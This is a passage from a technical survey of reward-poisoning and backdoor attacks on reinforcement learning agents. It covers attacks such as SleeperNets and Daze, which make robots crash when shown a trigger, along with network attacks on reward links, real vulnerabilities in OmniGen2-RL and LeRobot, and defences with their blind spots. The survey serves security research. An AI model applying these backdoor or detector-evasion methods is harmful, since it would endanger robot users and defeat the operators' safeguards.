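Fixed false rewards can fail to teach the action the attacker wants, and an attacker who waits until a run is over can avoid this. Suppose the attacker wants a car to brake whenever it sees a trigger, but braking lowers its reward over the rest of the run by 30 points. If the attacker reports 1 for braking and −1 for any other action, braking is worth −29 in total and driving on is worth −1, so the car drives on. Once the run is over, the attacker can see the later rewards and adjust the false reward to cancel them, so that only the 1 or −1 counts and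 the car learns to brake. The attacker also corrects the reward just before the trigger, so that the tampering doesn't distort what the car learns about ordinary states.

In six environments, including driving, trading and video games, the agents took the target action 100% of the time when the trigger was present and kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. In a motorway-merging task, agents attacked with a version of TrojDRL that couldn't change actions took the target action 57.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a similar version of BadRL. Each result is averaged over three training runs.

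BadRL shows that tampering with samples can require extensive knowledge. Its attacker needs full access to the victim's task to train a Q-network that finds the most damaging moments to attack. Rathbun and colleagues consider such access unlikely if the victim trains on a private task. The extra knowledge didn't help in the merging task.

The lowest tampering rates in *SleeperNets* require more access than its description of the attacker suggests. Rathbun and colleagues cut the rate to 0.001% of samples in Breakout by tampering only when the backdoor's success rate was below 100%. The attacker can't measure that success rate from the stored runs, because it adds the trigger after the agent has acted. It has to show the trigger to the current policy and see how the policy responds.

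### When the attacker wrote the simulator

The main objection to Li and colleagues' claim is that a simulator's author already knows how it is built. In Daze, the 2026 attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker is that author, who publishes the simulator without knowing who will use it, for which task, or with what rewards.

If the agent ignores a trigger, the simulator executes random actions for a while as punishment. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't execute it and returns the same state without the trigger. The agent therefore never experiences the target action's consequences during training, however harmful they would be in reality. For example, a robot can learn to accelerate into a crossing when the trigger appears without ever experiencing a crash.

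Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears and is also the best policy for the original task. The proof's only assumption about the task is that acting at random is never part of a best policy.

In three simulated robot tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of the training states. Agents trained under Daze came within 0.2 of the target action in 92.4% to 98.5% of tests, compared with at most 65.5% for TrojDRL and 7.5% for *SleeperNets*. Without the trigger, the Daze agents performed about as well as agents trained in an unaltered simulator. The largest loss was in half-cheetah, where the return fell from 1,736 to 1,628. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the two older attacks to continuous actions themselves, so better adaptations might succeed much more often. In four Atari games, which have discrete actions,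 Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time and *SleeperNets* 100%.

The backdoor also worked on real robots. Rathbun and colleagues trained policies for a TurtleBot2 to cross an intersection and for a Fetch robot to carry a ball to a table. When the trigger appeared in front of the depth camera, the TurtleBot2 drove into another robot, and the Fetch turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

To cause harm with a backdoor, an attacker must know something about where the robot will work. They have to choose a trigger they can show the robot later and an action that is dangerous in that setting. For the simulated robots, Rathbun and colleagues chose a target action that they knew would make the agent fall over or stop. An attacker who doesn't know how the robot will be used can still plant the backdoor, but can only guess what it will do.

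Even an outsider might not need to know how the simulator is built. Rathbun and colleagues' algorithm for Daze is a wrapper, a piece of code that sits on the link between the learner and an unaltered simulator and changes only actions and states. A man-in-the-middle who could change messages in both directions could do the same with the same knowledge. The simulator's author has the advantage of being able to hide the changes among the random variations that many simulators introduce on purpose.

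### Comparing attackers with the same aim

| Attack | Position | Reads | Writes | Must know beforehand | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling by Li and colleagues | Link, with access to the policy | Trajectories, policy parameters | Rewards | How the learner adapts, which batch is which | Poor starting policies, with one training run per result |
| U2 | Link, over many learners | States, actions, rewards | Rewards | States and actions, discount factor, starting states, noise level | Proof that the attacker can force a target policy |
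| Transferable environment poisoning | Simulator's settings | Policy or behaviour | Terrain | Transition probabilities and how the settings affect them | Target action in nearly 100% of target states |
| Xu's later attack | Simulator's settings | States, actions | Terrain or wind | Examples of the target behaviour | Over 90% similarity to the target behaviour |
| *SleeperNets* | Learner's stored data | Finished trajectories | States, rewards | Discount factor, format of the data | 100% response to the trigger |
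| Daze | Simulator, or a wrapper around it | Actions | States, executed actions | Possible actions, a usable trigger | 92% to 99.9% response to the trigger |

The attackers in the table have different goals, so the column on prior knowledge alone doesn't show which position is easier. An attacker who only wants to ruin training needs to know little in either position. An attacker on the link can reverse the rewards, and one in the simulator can execute random actions all the time.

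To force a target policy, an attacker needs information about the task, whether on the link or in the simulator. In U2, the attacker collects it from the traffic of many learners, while Xu's attacker practises in the environment beforehand. The link is the better position for an attacker who can't run the simulator, if there are enough victims to learn from. For planting a backdoor, the simulator is at least as good, since Daze requires less information about the task than BadRL and doesn't require the rewards.

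The claim by Li and colleagues therefore holds for an intruder who wants to change how an unfamiliar simulator's world works. They would have to understand the program first, whereas a reward in a message is a number they can multiply. The claim doesn't hold for the simulator's author, or for someone who only needs to change its settings. Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, is another exception. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that alters a participant's local environment and damages the shared model without full knowledge of the task.

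### Rewards that never cross the link

All this assumes that the attacker on the link can see the rewards. If the simulator returns only states, as MuJoCo does, reward scaling and U2 are impossible in their published form. To influence the rewards through false states, the attacker has to know how the learner computes rewards from states.

The half-cheetah task, which penalizes the robot for missing a goal speed, shows how much harder this is. Suppose the goal is 1.5 and the robot runs at 1.2, for a penalty of 0.3. To double the penalty, the attacker has to report a speed such as 0.9, which requires knowing the goal and finding the speed among the 17 numbers that describe the state. In meta reinforcement learning, the goal changes with every task and may not cross the link. The attacker can't reverse the reward, because no false speed can turn a penalty into a positive reward. A false speed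 also changes the policy's input, so the agent may act differently from then on.

Because half-cheetah runs on MuJoCo, the attack by Li and colleagues works on the connection between the reward code and the learner but not on the one between MuJoCo and the reward code, even if both are equally easy to break into.

Computing rewards on the learner's side doesn't stop attacks that never use rewards. Daze was designed for this arrangement, and Xu's later attacker observes only states and actions. *SleeperNets* still works too, because its attacker changes the rewards after the learner computes and stores them.

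## Observations of real systems: how exposed the link is

How easily an outsider could alter rewards depends mostly on where a system computes them and how they reach the learner. If the simulator and the learner run in the same program, there is no network traffic to intercept, but some current tools fetch rewards from a separate service over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. In 2026 a security researcher disclosed critical flaws in one such reward server and in a program that connects robots to their policies. Criminals have also broken into clusters that run AI software, but the reported harms were stolen computing power and exposed data, not altered rewards.

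### Simulator and learner on one machine

Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for simulators, connects the simulator to the learner with a function call that returns the reward as a value in memory. To change that reward, an outsider has to get code running inside the program, for instance by publishing a package that the practitioner installs. Such code could rewrite the policy just as easily, so the attacker wouldn't need to tamper with the rewards.

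Extra code on this link doesn't attract much attention, though, because practitioners routinely wrap a simulator in small programs that clip or rescale its rewards. A hostile wrapper would look much like a useful one. Rathbun and colleagues built Daze as a wrapper, although it doesn't change the rewards.

Many set-ups run several copies of the simulator at once, each in its own process. Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, LeRobot, now does this by default when it tests policies in simulation, and the company's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) reports that it makes testing up to twice as fast. The samples pass through channels between processes but never leave the machine. The operating system normally keeps other users out of these channels, so an attacker needs the practitioner's own account or administrator rights.

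The same release includes two general-purpose reward models, which estimate a robot's progress on its task from video. Scripts save the models' score for each frame in a dataset that can be used for later training, so an attacker would do better to tamper with the stored file than with the connection to a simulator.

### Rewards from a scoring service

A reward model can be a large neural network that needs its own graphics processors, which is one reason to run it as a separate service. verl-omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* describes this setup for a tool that trains image-generating models. The tool converts each generated image to a JPEG file and sends it with the prompt to the service over HTTP, and the service returns a score. The tool sends all the images in a batch at the same time. verl-omni's *Reward Interface* specifies that the reply is a list of numbers.

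This closely resembles the link that the theory assumes. An attacker who could read and rewrite this traffic would see the image, the prompt and the score, and could replace the score with any number. They would not see the policy's parameters, so they couldn't calculate δ in the way Li and colleagues propose. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number would have no effect if the learner normalised them. But the attacker could raise the score of every image that contains, say, a particular logo, without knowing anything about the simulator or the learning algorithm.

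The attacker could even swap the replies to two requests without changing any score, so that each image gets the other's score. The late rewards in Pong did damage in a similar way, because they were credited to the wrong actions.

How exposed the traffic is depends on the address the user enters for the service, which can run on the same machine, elsewhere in a private network or across the internet. On a private network, an attacker would first have to break in. Plain HTTP doesn't encrypt messages or prove who sent them, while HTTPS does both if the user sets it up properly.

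### Answers from machines the operator doesn't control

*INTELLECT-2* describes a language model trained with the help of computers around the world, many of which could be ordinary consumer machines. Rollout workers generate answers with the current policy, and validators check them. Training workers collect the verified answers, update the policy with GRPO and send the new version back to the rollout workers through a branching network of servers. The rollout workers keep generating answers while the new version is being sent.

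The validators use TOPLOC, a method based on locality-sensitive hashing. An ordinary hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. This would be too strict here, because honest workers with different graphics cards can get slightly different numbers from the same model. A locality-sensitive hash gives similar data similar fingerprints, so a validator can accept small rounding differences and still detect that a worker used a different model. Validation is also much faster than generation, so the operator still saves work by having others generate the answers.

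A fingerprint of this kind shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the reward for that answer is correct. If a rollout worker also computed the reward, someone would have to check the reward separately. This takes little compute for a mathematics problem with a known result, since a program only has to compare the answer with that result.

The protection also depends on where the tampering happens. An answer rewritten on its way to the validators should no longer match its fingerprint, but one rewritten between the validators and the training workers would already have passed the check. Tampering with the new policy as it is sent out would probably just waste computing time, because honest workers would run the wrong model and the validators would reject their answers.

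Delays are less dangerous here than they were in Pong. The learner trains on complete answers, so a late answer still has its own reward attached and merely comes from an older version of the policy.

### The flaw in a reward server

Python programs often exchange data in a format called pickle, which is convenient but unsafe because a crafted pickle file can run code on the machine that loads it (The Hacker News, 2026). Both flaws disclosed in 2026 are examples of what security researchers call unsafe deserialization. In each case, the program loads pickled data from anyone who can reach it over the network.

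CVE-2026-25873 is a publicly catalogued flaw in the reward server of OmniGen2-RL, the reinforcement learning code for an image generator from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to GCVE (2026), which reproduces the official entry of 18 March, an attacker can run any command on the server without a password. They could therefore make it return any scores they liked, which would be at least as bad for the learner as an attacker on the link. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, since the false scores would come from the real server.

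The missing password would be a much smaller problem if the format were safe. A stranger could still have their own images scored, but this wouldn't change the scores the learner receives.

The entry also refers to code in a reward proxy. A proxy relays messages between other programs, so someone who took it over could carry out a man-in-the-middle attack.

It is unclear whether the developers have fixed the flaw. The official entry links to a proposed code change and labels it a patch, but CodeTriage's *omnigen2*, which is undated, lists a fix for this flaw among the project's open issues. VulnCheck's *OmniGen2-RL Reward Server Unsafe Deserialization RCE* gives no range of affected versions, so users have to check whether their copy of the code contains the change.

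### The flaw in LeRobot

CVE-2026-25874 concerns the part of LeRobot that lets a robot use a policy running on a more powerful computer. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes two programs, a policy server and a robot client, which may run on different machines. The client sends the robot's observations, and the server returns a series of actions, 50 by default, which the robot can carry out while the server works on the next series. The commands in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* use an address that only the same machine can reach, so the server is exposed only if the user changes the address. But the guide presents use over a network as a normal option.

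The connection has two separate weaknesses. It uses pickle unsafely, which lets an attacker run code on the server or on the robot's computer. The two programs also neither authenticate each other nor encrypt their messages, so anyone on the network path could read the observations and change the actions without exploiting pickle.

This connection carries no training rewards, because LeRobot uses it to run an already trained policy. Changing its messages could make a robot move dangerously without changing the policy, as in the attack that Rani and Franceschetti study. False data could still enter training if someone recorded these runs and later trained on them. Version 0.6.0 encourages a workflow like this, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it makes a mistake, and uses the recorded correction in the next round of training.

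An attacker who had taken over the policy server could take a more direct route and replace the policy file itself. According to The Hacker News, the security company Resecurity includes corrupted models among the possible consequences.

The flaw affects all versions up to 0.5.1, according to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026). A researcher using the name chenpinji reported it in December 2025. The LeRobot team replied in January that this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Valentin Lobstein, the VulnCheck researcher who also found the OmniGen2-RL flaw, later found the LeRobot flaw independently and confirmed it in version 0.4.3. The code contained comments meant to make an automatic security checker ignore the unsafe lines. Steven Palma, the project's tech lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a tool for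 research and prototypes, so security in deployment had not been a strong focus.

VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* announced a fix for version 0.6.0. That version came out on 7 July 2026, and its announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this one. OSV's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), a database entry last changed on 16 July, still lists no fixed version. It gives 0.5.1 as the last affected version, but that limit comes from the official entry, which VulnCheck last updated two weeks before 0.6.0 came out. The fix may well be in 0.6.0, but these sources don't confirm it.

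### What the severity scores measure

Both flaws have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage they could do to the machine that has it. Both entries set the impact on other systems to "none", so the scores don't account for a model on another machine that learns from false rewards, or a robot that follows false instructions. They also don't measure how many people run the software where outsiders can reach it.

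For both flaws, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded that a working demonstration of an attack existed, which is one level below evidence of actual attacks. It made each assessment within a day of the entry's publication, so neither reflects what happened afterwards. A later statistical forecast, dated 25 May 2026, put the chance of an attack using the reward server's flaw in the following 30 days at about 0.1%, lower than for most catalogued flaws. Attackers usually look for software that many organisations run, so a research project's reward server is an unlikely target.

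### Break-ins at Ray clusters

Ray is a framework that spreads a Python program over many machines. In its reinforcement learning library, some machines run simulators and collect samples while others update the policy, so trajectories regularly travel across the cluster. Ray is designed to run code for anyone who can submit jobs to a cluster, but a remote attacker can also run code in versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the ones named in MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*.

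Anyscale, the company behind Ray, holds that users have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) quotes it as saying that the missing authentication is not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Since version 2.52.0, Ray can require a token, a kind of password, but users who upgrade must also turn this check on.

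Many users evidently left their Ray servers open to strangers. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported the first wave of attacks, which the company named ShadowRay. A second wave followed in November 2025. By then, Oligo had counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

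These counts are very uncertain. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found only 315 affected machines in the same month that Oligo spoke of thousands. The counting method can evidently change the result by a factor of ten or more, so part of the apparent growth since then may not be real. The figures also don't show how many of the clusters were used for reinforcement learning, which is only one of Ray's uses.

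The attackers' goals are clearer. In the first wave, they stole computing power and exposed sensitive data, according to MITRE ATT&CK (2024). In the second, a group calling itself IronErn440 used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency.

If a cluster had been training an agent, the same access would have allowed far more than a sampling attack, because an intruder who can run code there could change the rewards in transit, the stored trajectories, the training program or the finished policy. The break-ins therefore confirm that outsiders reach such systems, as Li and colleagues assume, but they are not documented cases of reward tampering. Most intruders would also have little reason to try it. Cryptocurrency mining makes money immediately, whatever the victim is training, while a spoiled policy is valuable only to someone who wants to harm that model or its users.

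Reward tampering would also be harder to discover than mining, which keeps processors visibly busy. A learner given false rewards uses as much computing power as usual, and its poor results may look like another failed experiment. The language-model team whose bug reversed the sign of the reward was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

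## Evidence on detecting, preventing and tolerating tampered samples

Standard network security can stop an attacker on the link between the simulator and the learner from changing rewards unnoticed, as long as the attacker controls neither machine. If the attacker controls one of them, the learner has to detect the false samples or learn well despite them. Researchers have proved that both are possible, but only under conditions that many training runs don't meet, such as a Q-function learned from clean data or an attacker who alters few runs.

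### Protecting the link

Encryption stops an attacker on the link from reading the samples. This defeats U2, in which the attacker learns the task from the traffic. But encryption alone doesn't stop the attacker from changing the samples. With some encryption methods, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. Computers usually store a reward's sign in a single bit, so an attacker who knew where the reward was in the message could change its sign without reading it.

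Message authentication prevents the learner from accepting tampered rewards. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation. If someone without the key has changed the reward, the codes don't match and the learner rejects the message. Outgoing actions need a code too, or an attacker could still replace them on their way to the simulator.

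An attacker could also record a genuine message with its code and send it again later. If the sender numbers each message and includes the number in the code, the receiver can detect messages that are repeated, missing or out of order. Each reward should also carry the number of the action that earned it, because correct order alone hardly helped in the Pong experiments.

With a time limit, the learner treats a message that takes too long as a fault. Stopping at that point is safer than skipping the missing sample. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, averaging 1, and B always gives 0.8. If the attacker blocks half of the messages that report a 2 and the learner skips the gaps, A's average falls to 0.67, below B's, although every reward that arrives is genuine. A learner that stops avoids this error, but the attacker can then halt training at will. Encryption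 also helps, because an attacker who can't read the rewards doesn't know which ones to block.

TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, combines encryption, authentication and message numbering. It would stop an attacker from changing an image's score in transit from a scoring service, or from swapping the scores of two images. The operator has to set time limits separately.

None of these measures helps if the attacker controls the simulator or the learner's machine. A hostile simulator has the key, so it can attach valid codes to false samples. The attacker in Daze could do this, as could anyone who takes over a reward server through a flaw like the one in OmniGen2-RL. On the learner's side, an intruder can wait until a sample has passed the check and then change it in storage, as in *SleeperNets*. Authentication probably wouldn't stop the published attack by Li, Lei and Zhu either, because an attacker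 who can read the policy in the learner's memory could probably read the key there too. It would still stop a simpler attacker who has access only to the network and reverses every reward.

Digital signatures give slightly more protection. The simulator signs each sample with a private key, and the learner needs only a public key to check it. An intruder on the learner's machine therefore can't forge a signature for an altered sample, but could switch off the check or change the policy directly.

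Control engineers have another safeguard against replayed recordings. Rani and Franceschetti describe how the controller can hide a small random signal, called a watermark, in its commands. An old recording can then be detected because its readings don't respond to the signal. A watermark wouldn't expose altered rewards, since the states that arrive with them are genuine and still respond to the signal.

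### Checking samples against a learned Q-function

An operator can detect false rewards most directly by recomputing some of them on a trusted machine, much as validators in *INTELLECT-2* check the work of outside contributors. If 2% of the rewards are false, as in the strongest Hopper attack, checking 100 at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.05% are false, the operator needs about 6,000 checks for a 95% chance. This method requires a trusted copy of the reward code and can't detect false states.

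Bellman Deviation Detection, the method of Rani and Franceschetti, needs no model of the simulated world. It relies on the fact that an accurate Q-value equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the detector computes the difference

$$d(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$$

where $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are the agent's learned estimates, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. It then averages these deviations separately for each state and action, which removes the effect of random noise. It leaves out pairs with too few samples for a reliable average.

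The averages would approach zero if the estimates were perfect and nobody interfered. If each estimate can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the error in $\hat Q$ shifts an average by at most $\epsilon$ and the error in $\hat V$ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. The detector therefore raises an alarm when the absolute value of any average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this threshold is 0.095.

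Suppose the agent values an action at 10, receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state worth 10. The deviation is 10 − 1 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If an attacker's false readings show states worth 9.5 on average, the average deviation rises to 0.45 and sets off the alarm. If they show states worth 9.9 on average, it rises only to 0.09, and the attack goes undetected.

The attacker's false readings follow their own model of the world, $\hat P$, which they have learned by watching. The value drift measures how far this model's errors shift the expected value of an action:

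$$\Phi(s,a)=\left|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big)\right|$$

Errors in the agent's estimates can hide up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of this drift, and what remains still has to exceed the threshold. Rani and Franceschetti therefore guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough samples, if the smallest drift over all states and actions satisfies

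$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

In the example, the smallest drift must exceed 0.19. The operator doesn't need to know $\epsilon$ exactly, but an overestimate makes the detector less sensitive. Assuming an error of 0.1 instead of 0.05 raises the required drift to 0.38.

This condition is stricter than it needs to be, although Rani and Franceschetti call it necessary as well as sufficient. It concerns the smallest drift, but the largest average deviation triggers the alarm. An attacker who models one action in one state perfectly reduces the smallest drift to zero, but errors elsewhere can still set off the alarm.

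### Attackers who come and go, and how long the agent must learn

An attacker can dilute the deviations by tampering only some of the time. If they are active for a share ν of the steps, the condition becomes

$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

An attacker who is active half the time must therefore cause a drift of more than 0.38 before detection is certain.

If an attack starts late, the guarantee still holds, but the alarm comes later. Suppose the detector has averaged 10,000 honest samples of an action when an attack with a drift of 0.38 begins. Even if the agent's estimates are exact, it takes about 3,300 false samples to push the average past 0.095. Averaging only recent samples would make the detector react sooner, but the average would be noisier.

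Detection depends on who knows the system better. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the time the agent needs to learn grows in proportion to the time $t_b$ that the attacker has spent watching, and that no detector can improve on this proportional growth. For their method, the required time is of order

$$\frac{t_b(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The fraction that multiplies $t_b$ grows steeply with the discount factor. It is about 9 at γ = 0.4, the value used to test the method, and 3,610 at γ = 0.9, so an agent that plans far ahead may need a very long head start.

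In the test, an agent moved along a line of eleven positions and earned the most at the centre. The agent learned from 5,000 samples and the attacker from 1,000. The largest average deviation rose above the threshold during an attack and stayed below it otherwise. Rani and Franceschetti then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. A straight line separated the combinations where detection usually worked from those where it usually failed, as the theory predicts. The researchers have not yet extended the method to neural networks or continuous states.

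### Why the detector can't protect training from the start

Rani and Franceschetti designed their detector to catch false state readings after training, but it would also react to false rewards. If an attacker subtracted 0.5 from the reward every time the agent picked A, the average deviation for A would shift by 0.5, however rarely the agent picked it. But a no-regret learner soon stops picking A, so the detector might leave A out for having too few samples.

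The more serious problem is that the Q-function has to be learned from clean data. Suppose that in a one-step task, an attacker has reported a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 for action A since the first sample. The agent learns a Q-value of 0.5, the deviations from it average zero, and the detector raises no alarm. If the attacker then stopped, the true rewards of 1 would trigger the alarm.

This method therefore gives no direct protection to a learner that is under a sampling attack from the first sample. It would be more useful for an agent that trained on a trusted simulator and later continues on an untrusted one, if the task stays the same.

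### Learners that tolerate a limited amount of tampering

Some algorithms keep learning without knowing which samples are false. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee of this for multi-step tasks in which an attacker can change both rewards and transitions. The learner doesn't need to know how much tampering to expect, and its regret grows with the total amount.

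Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the bound. They measure the size of the changes, whereas Lykouris and colleagues count the altered runs. Against an attacker who sees each action before deciding what to change, one of their algorithms has a regret of order

$$\sqrt T+(C^p+C^r)^2$$

over $T$ runs, where $C^r$ is the total change to the rewards and $C^p$ the total change to the transition probabilities. Their other algorithm, BARBAR-RL, assumes that the attacker has to decide before seeing the learner's policy for the run. Its regret is at most of order

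$$\sqrt T+(1+C^p)(C^p+C^r)$$

which reduces to $\sqrt T+C^r$ if the attacker changes only rewards. (Rangi and colleagues attribute the squared bound to BARBAR-RL, but Chen and colleagues state it for the other algorithm.)

The table compares the bounds over a million runs worth at most one point each, assuming the attacker changes only rewards and shifts each altered run by a full point. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

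| Total tampering | Lykouris and colleagues | BARBAR-RL | Chen and colleagues, attacker sees each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30,900 | 1,030 | 1,900 |
| 300 | 390,000 | 1,300 | 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

Regret can't exceed 1,000,000 here, so the highest figures provide no guarantee. An attacker on the link normally sees the action before changing the reward, so the last column applies to sampling attacks. The guarantee in that column fails once the tampering reaches about $\sqrt T$, which is also roughly how much tampering it takes to force a target policy on an ordinary no-regret learner.

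BARBAR-RL tolerates tampering because it never discards a policy permanently. It tries worse-looking policies less often, with a frequency roughly proportional to one over the square of the policy's estimated shortfall. If false rewards make a good policy look bad early on, later samples can correct the estimate. The ordinary agent stopped trying A after a single false reward, so it collected no later samples that could correct its estimate.

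These algorithms are hard to use in practice because they compare whole policies. A task with only 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per run has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their exploration procedure is computationally inefficient. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) continues work on the problem by comparing learners that assume different levels of tampering.

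### Filtering altered runs out of policy gradients

An attacker who tampers with a fixed share of the runs eventually exceeds any limit of order $\sqrt T$. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies such an attacker, who knows the task and the algorithm, watches everything, and can replace any reward or next state in up to a share ε of the runs.

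No learner can fully recover from such an attack. Zhang and colleagues construct two tasks that no single policy can solve well, and show that the attacker can make one look like the other. Any algorithm then has at least a one in four chance of failing, in some task, to come within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best return. With 1% of the runs altered and γ = 0.9, this is a loss of 0.05 in a task where the return can reach 10.

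Their positive results concern the natural policy gradient, which fits a linear model to the observed returns and uses it to update the policy. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, altering a share ε of runs adds a squared error of order ε to the fit. The policy's loss grows with the square root of that error, so it is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The unmodified algorithm therefore has some protection.

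If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a single one can ruin the fit. Zhang and colleagues' Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) measures each sample's influence on the model and finds the direction in which this influence varies most. If it varies too much, FPG removes samples with extreme influence, giving priority to the most extreme, and refits the model. The loss is then of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so halving the loss requires reducing the number of altered runs to a sixteenth.

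These guarantees are weak. For a task with two actions, a separate estimate for each state and the most favourable starting distribution, suppose that γ = 0.9, 1% of the runs are altered and the false rewards are between 0 and 1. The bound on the loss is then about 45, ignoring constants and logarithms, although the return can't exceed 10. The bound falls to 1 only if the attacker alters at most one run in 200,000. The proofs also require training to start from states and actions similar enough to those the best policy needs.

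The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO and tested the combination on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. The attacker altered 1% of the runs, reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. Plain TRPO failed completely in every task, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. With a multiplier of 100, the half-cheetah robot learned to run backwards with plain TRPO but still learned to run forwards with the filtered version.

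Moderate attacks did less harm. On Humanoid, the hardest task, plain TRPO learned well with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, and the filter detected altered runs more reliably as the multiplier grew. Even with a multiplier of 64, the average signal would still point in the right direction if the attacker spread the altered runs evenly, though at only 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 of its normal strength. The extreme values probably did much of the damage by adding noise, which a filter can remove. Zhang and colleagues did not test the subtler Hopper attack, in which the false rewards define a consistent task.

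The limit is on tampered runs, so an attack that alters a very small share of samples may still fall outside the guarantee. For example, an attacker who alters 1% of samples at random will tamper with about 63% of 100-step runs. When an attacker scales rewards, as in the attack by Li and colleagues, the altered batches contain no honest runs for a filter to use as a comparison.

### Working backwards from the false rewards

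In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy outperform every other policy by a fixed margin. The defender sees only the altered rewards but, using this assumption, can work out which true rewards could have led to them. The defender then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those possible true rewards.

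One example has a single state and seven actions. The best two actions have rewards of 10 and 9, and the attacker's target has a reward of 3. To give the target a lead of 1 with the smallest sum of squared changes, the attacker lowers the best two to 7 each and raises the target to 8. The exact tie one point below the target suggests tampering, so the defender picks at random among these three actions and earns 7.33 on average under the true rewards. Without the defence, the defender would always pick the target and earn 3.

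For this kind of attacker, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defender's policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the false ones. In a chain of four states, the undefended policy scored −0.42, the defended one 0.03, and the best possible one 0.34. The defence recovered a little over half of the loss.

The defender has to know the transition probabilities and how the attacker measures the size of its changes to the rewards. If the attacker minimises only the largest single change, then in some tasks no policy has a guaranteed minimum score. The defender also needs an upper limit on the target's lead. In the seven-action example, this limit is 2. An attacker willing to make larger changes could give the target a larger lead over every other action, and the defender would then choose the target, as it would without the defence.

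Setting the limit too high can also reduce the defender's reward. For two actions with untampered rewards of 10 and 9, the defender would treat the small gap as suspicious, choose each action half the time and lose half a point on average. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because it breaks the ties the defence relies on. Allowing for approximate ties helped in the noisy tests, but it can include harmless actions when there is no noise.

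In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which limit to use. The attacker and the defender interact over $T$ rounds, with new rewards in each round. The defender tries different limits and gradually favours those that score well. Its regret compared with the best fixed limit is of order $\sqrt T$. If the true rewards vary randomly around a stable average and the attacker never changes the target's lead, another algorithm reduces this to order $\log T$.

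Both algorithms need information that an attacker on the link would normally control. The $\sqrt T$ result requires the defender to learn their policy's true score after every round, and the $\log T$ result requires them to see all the true rewards and the attacker's strategy. A defender could get the true score from a separate test on a trusted machine, but not from the altered samples.

In a test with nine states, having the defender choose among 20 settings worked much faster than learning directly which of the 512 possible policies was best. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds both when the defender always used the middle setting and when there was no defence. Nika and colleagues also prove that regret can grow at the same rate for a defender who ignores how the attack works.

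Some tasks need no special learner because attacks that use little tampering fail on them anyway. The test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identifies such tasks for one target policy at a time. They extend it to an attacker who would accept any of several policies, but a single calculation covers those policies only if they all visit the same states. If an attacker would accept either of two actions in each of ten states, and the actions lead to different states, an engineer might have to check up to 1,024 policies.

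### Attack and defence as a game

Most of these defences work against one kind of attacker, who can respond by changing the attack. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead look for the policy that does best against the worst permitted attack. The victim commits to a policy first, and the attacker then chooses the most damaging response. Li and colleagues' attempt at robust training, which gave mixed results, uses the same order.

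Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is comparatively easy. McMahan and colleagues treat each opportunity to change a state, observation, action or reward as a step in a new Markov decision process in which the attacker is the agent. Standard methods solve this process in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values.

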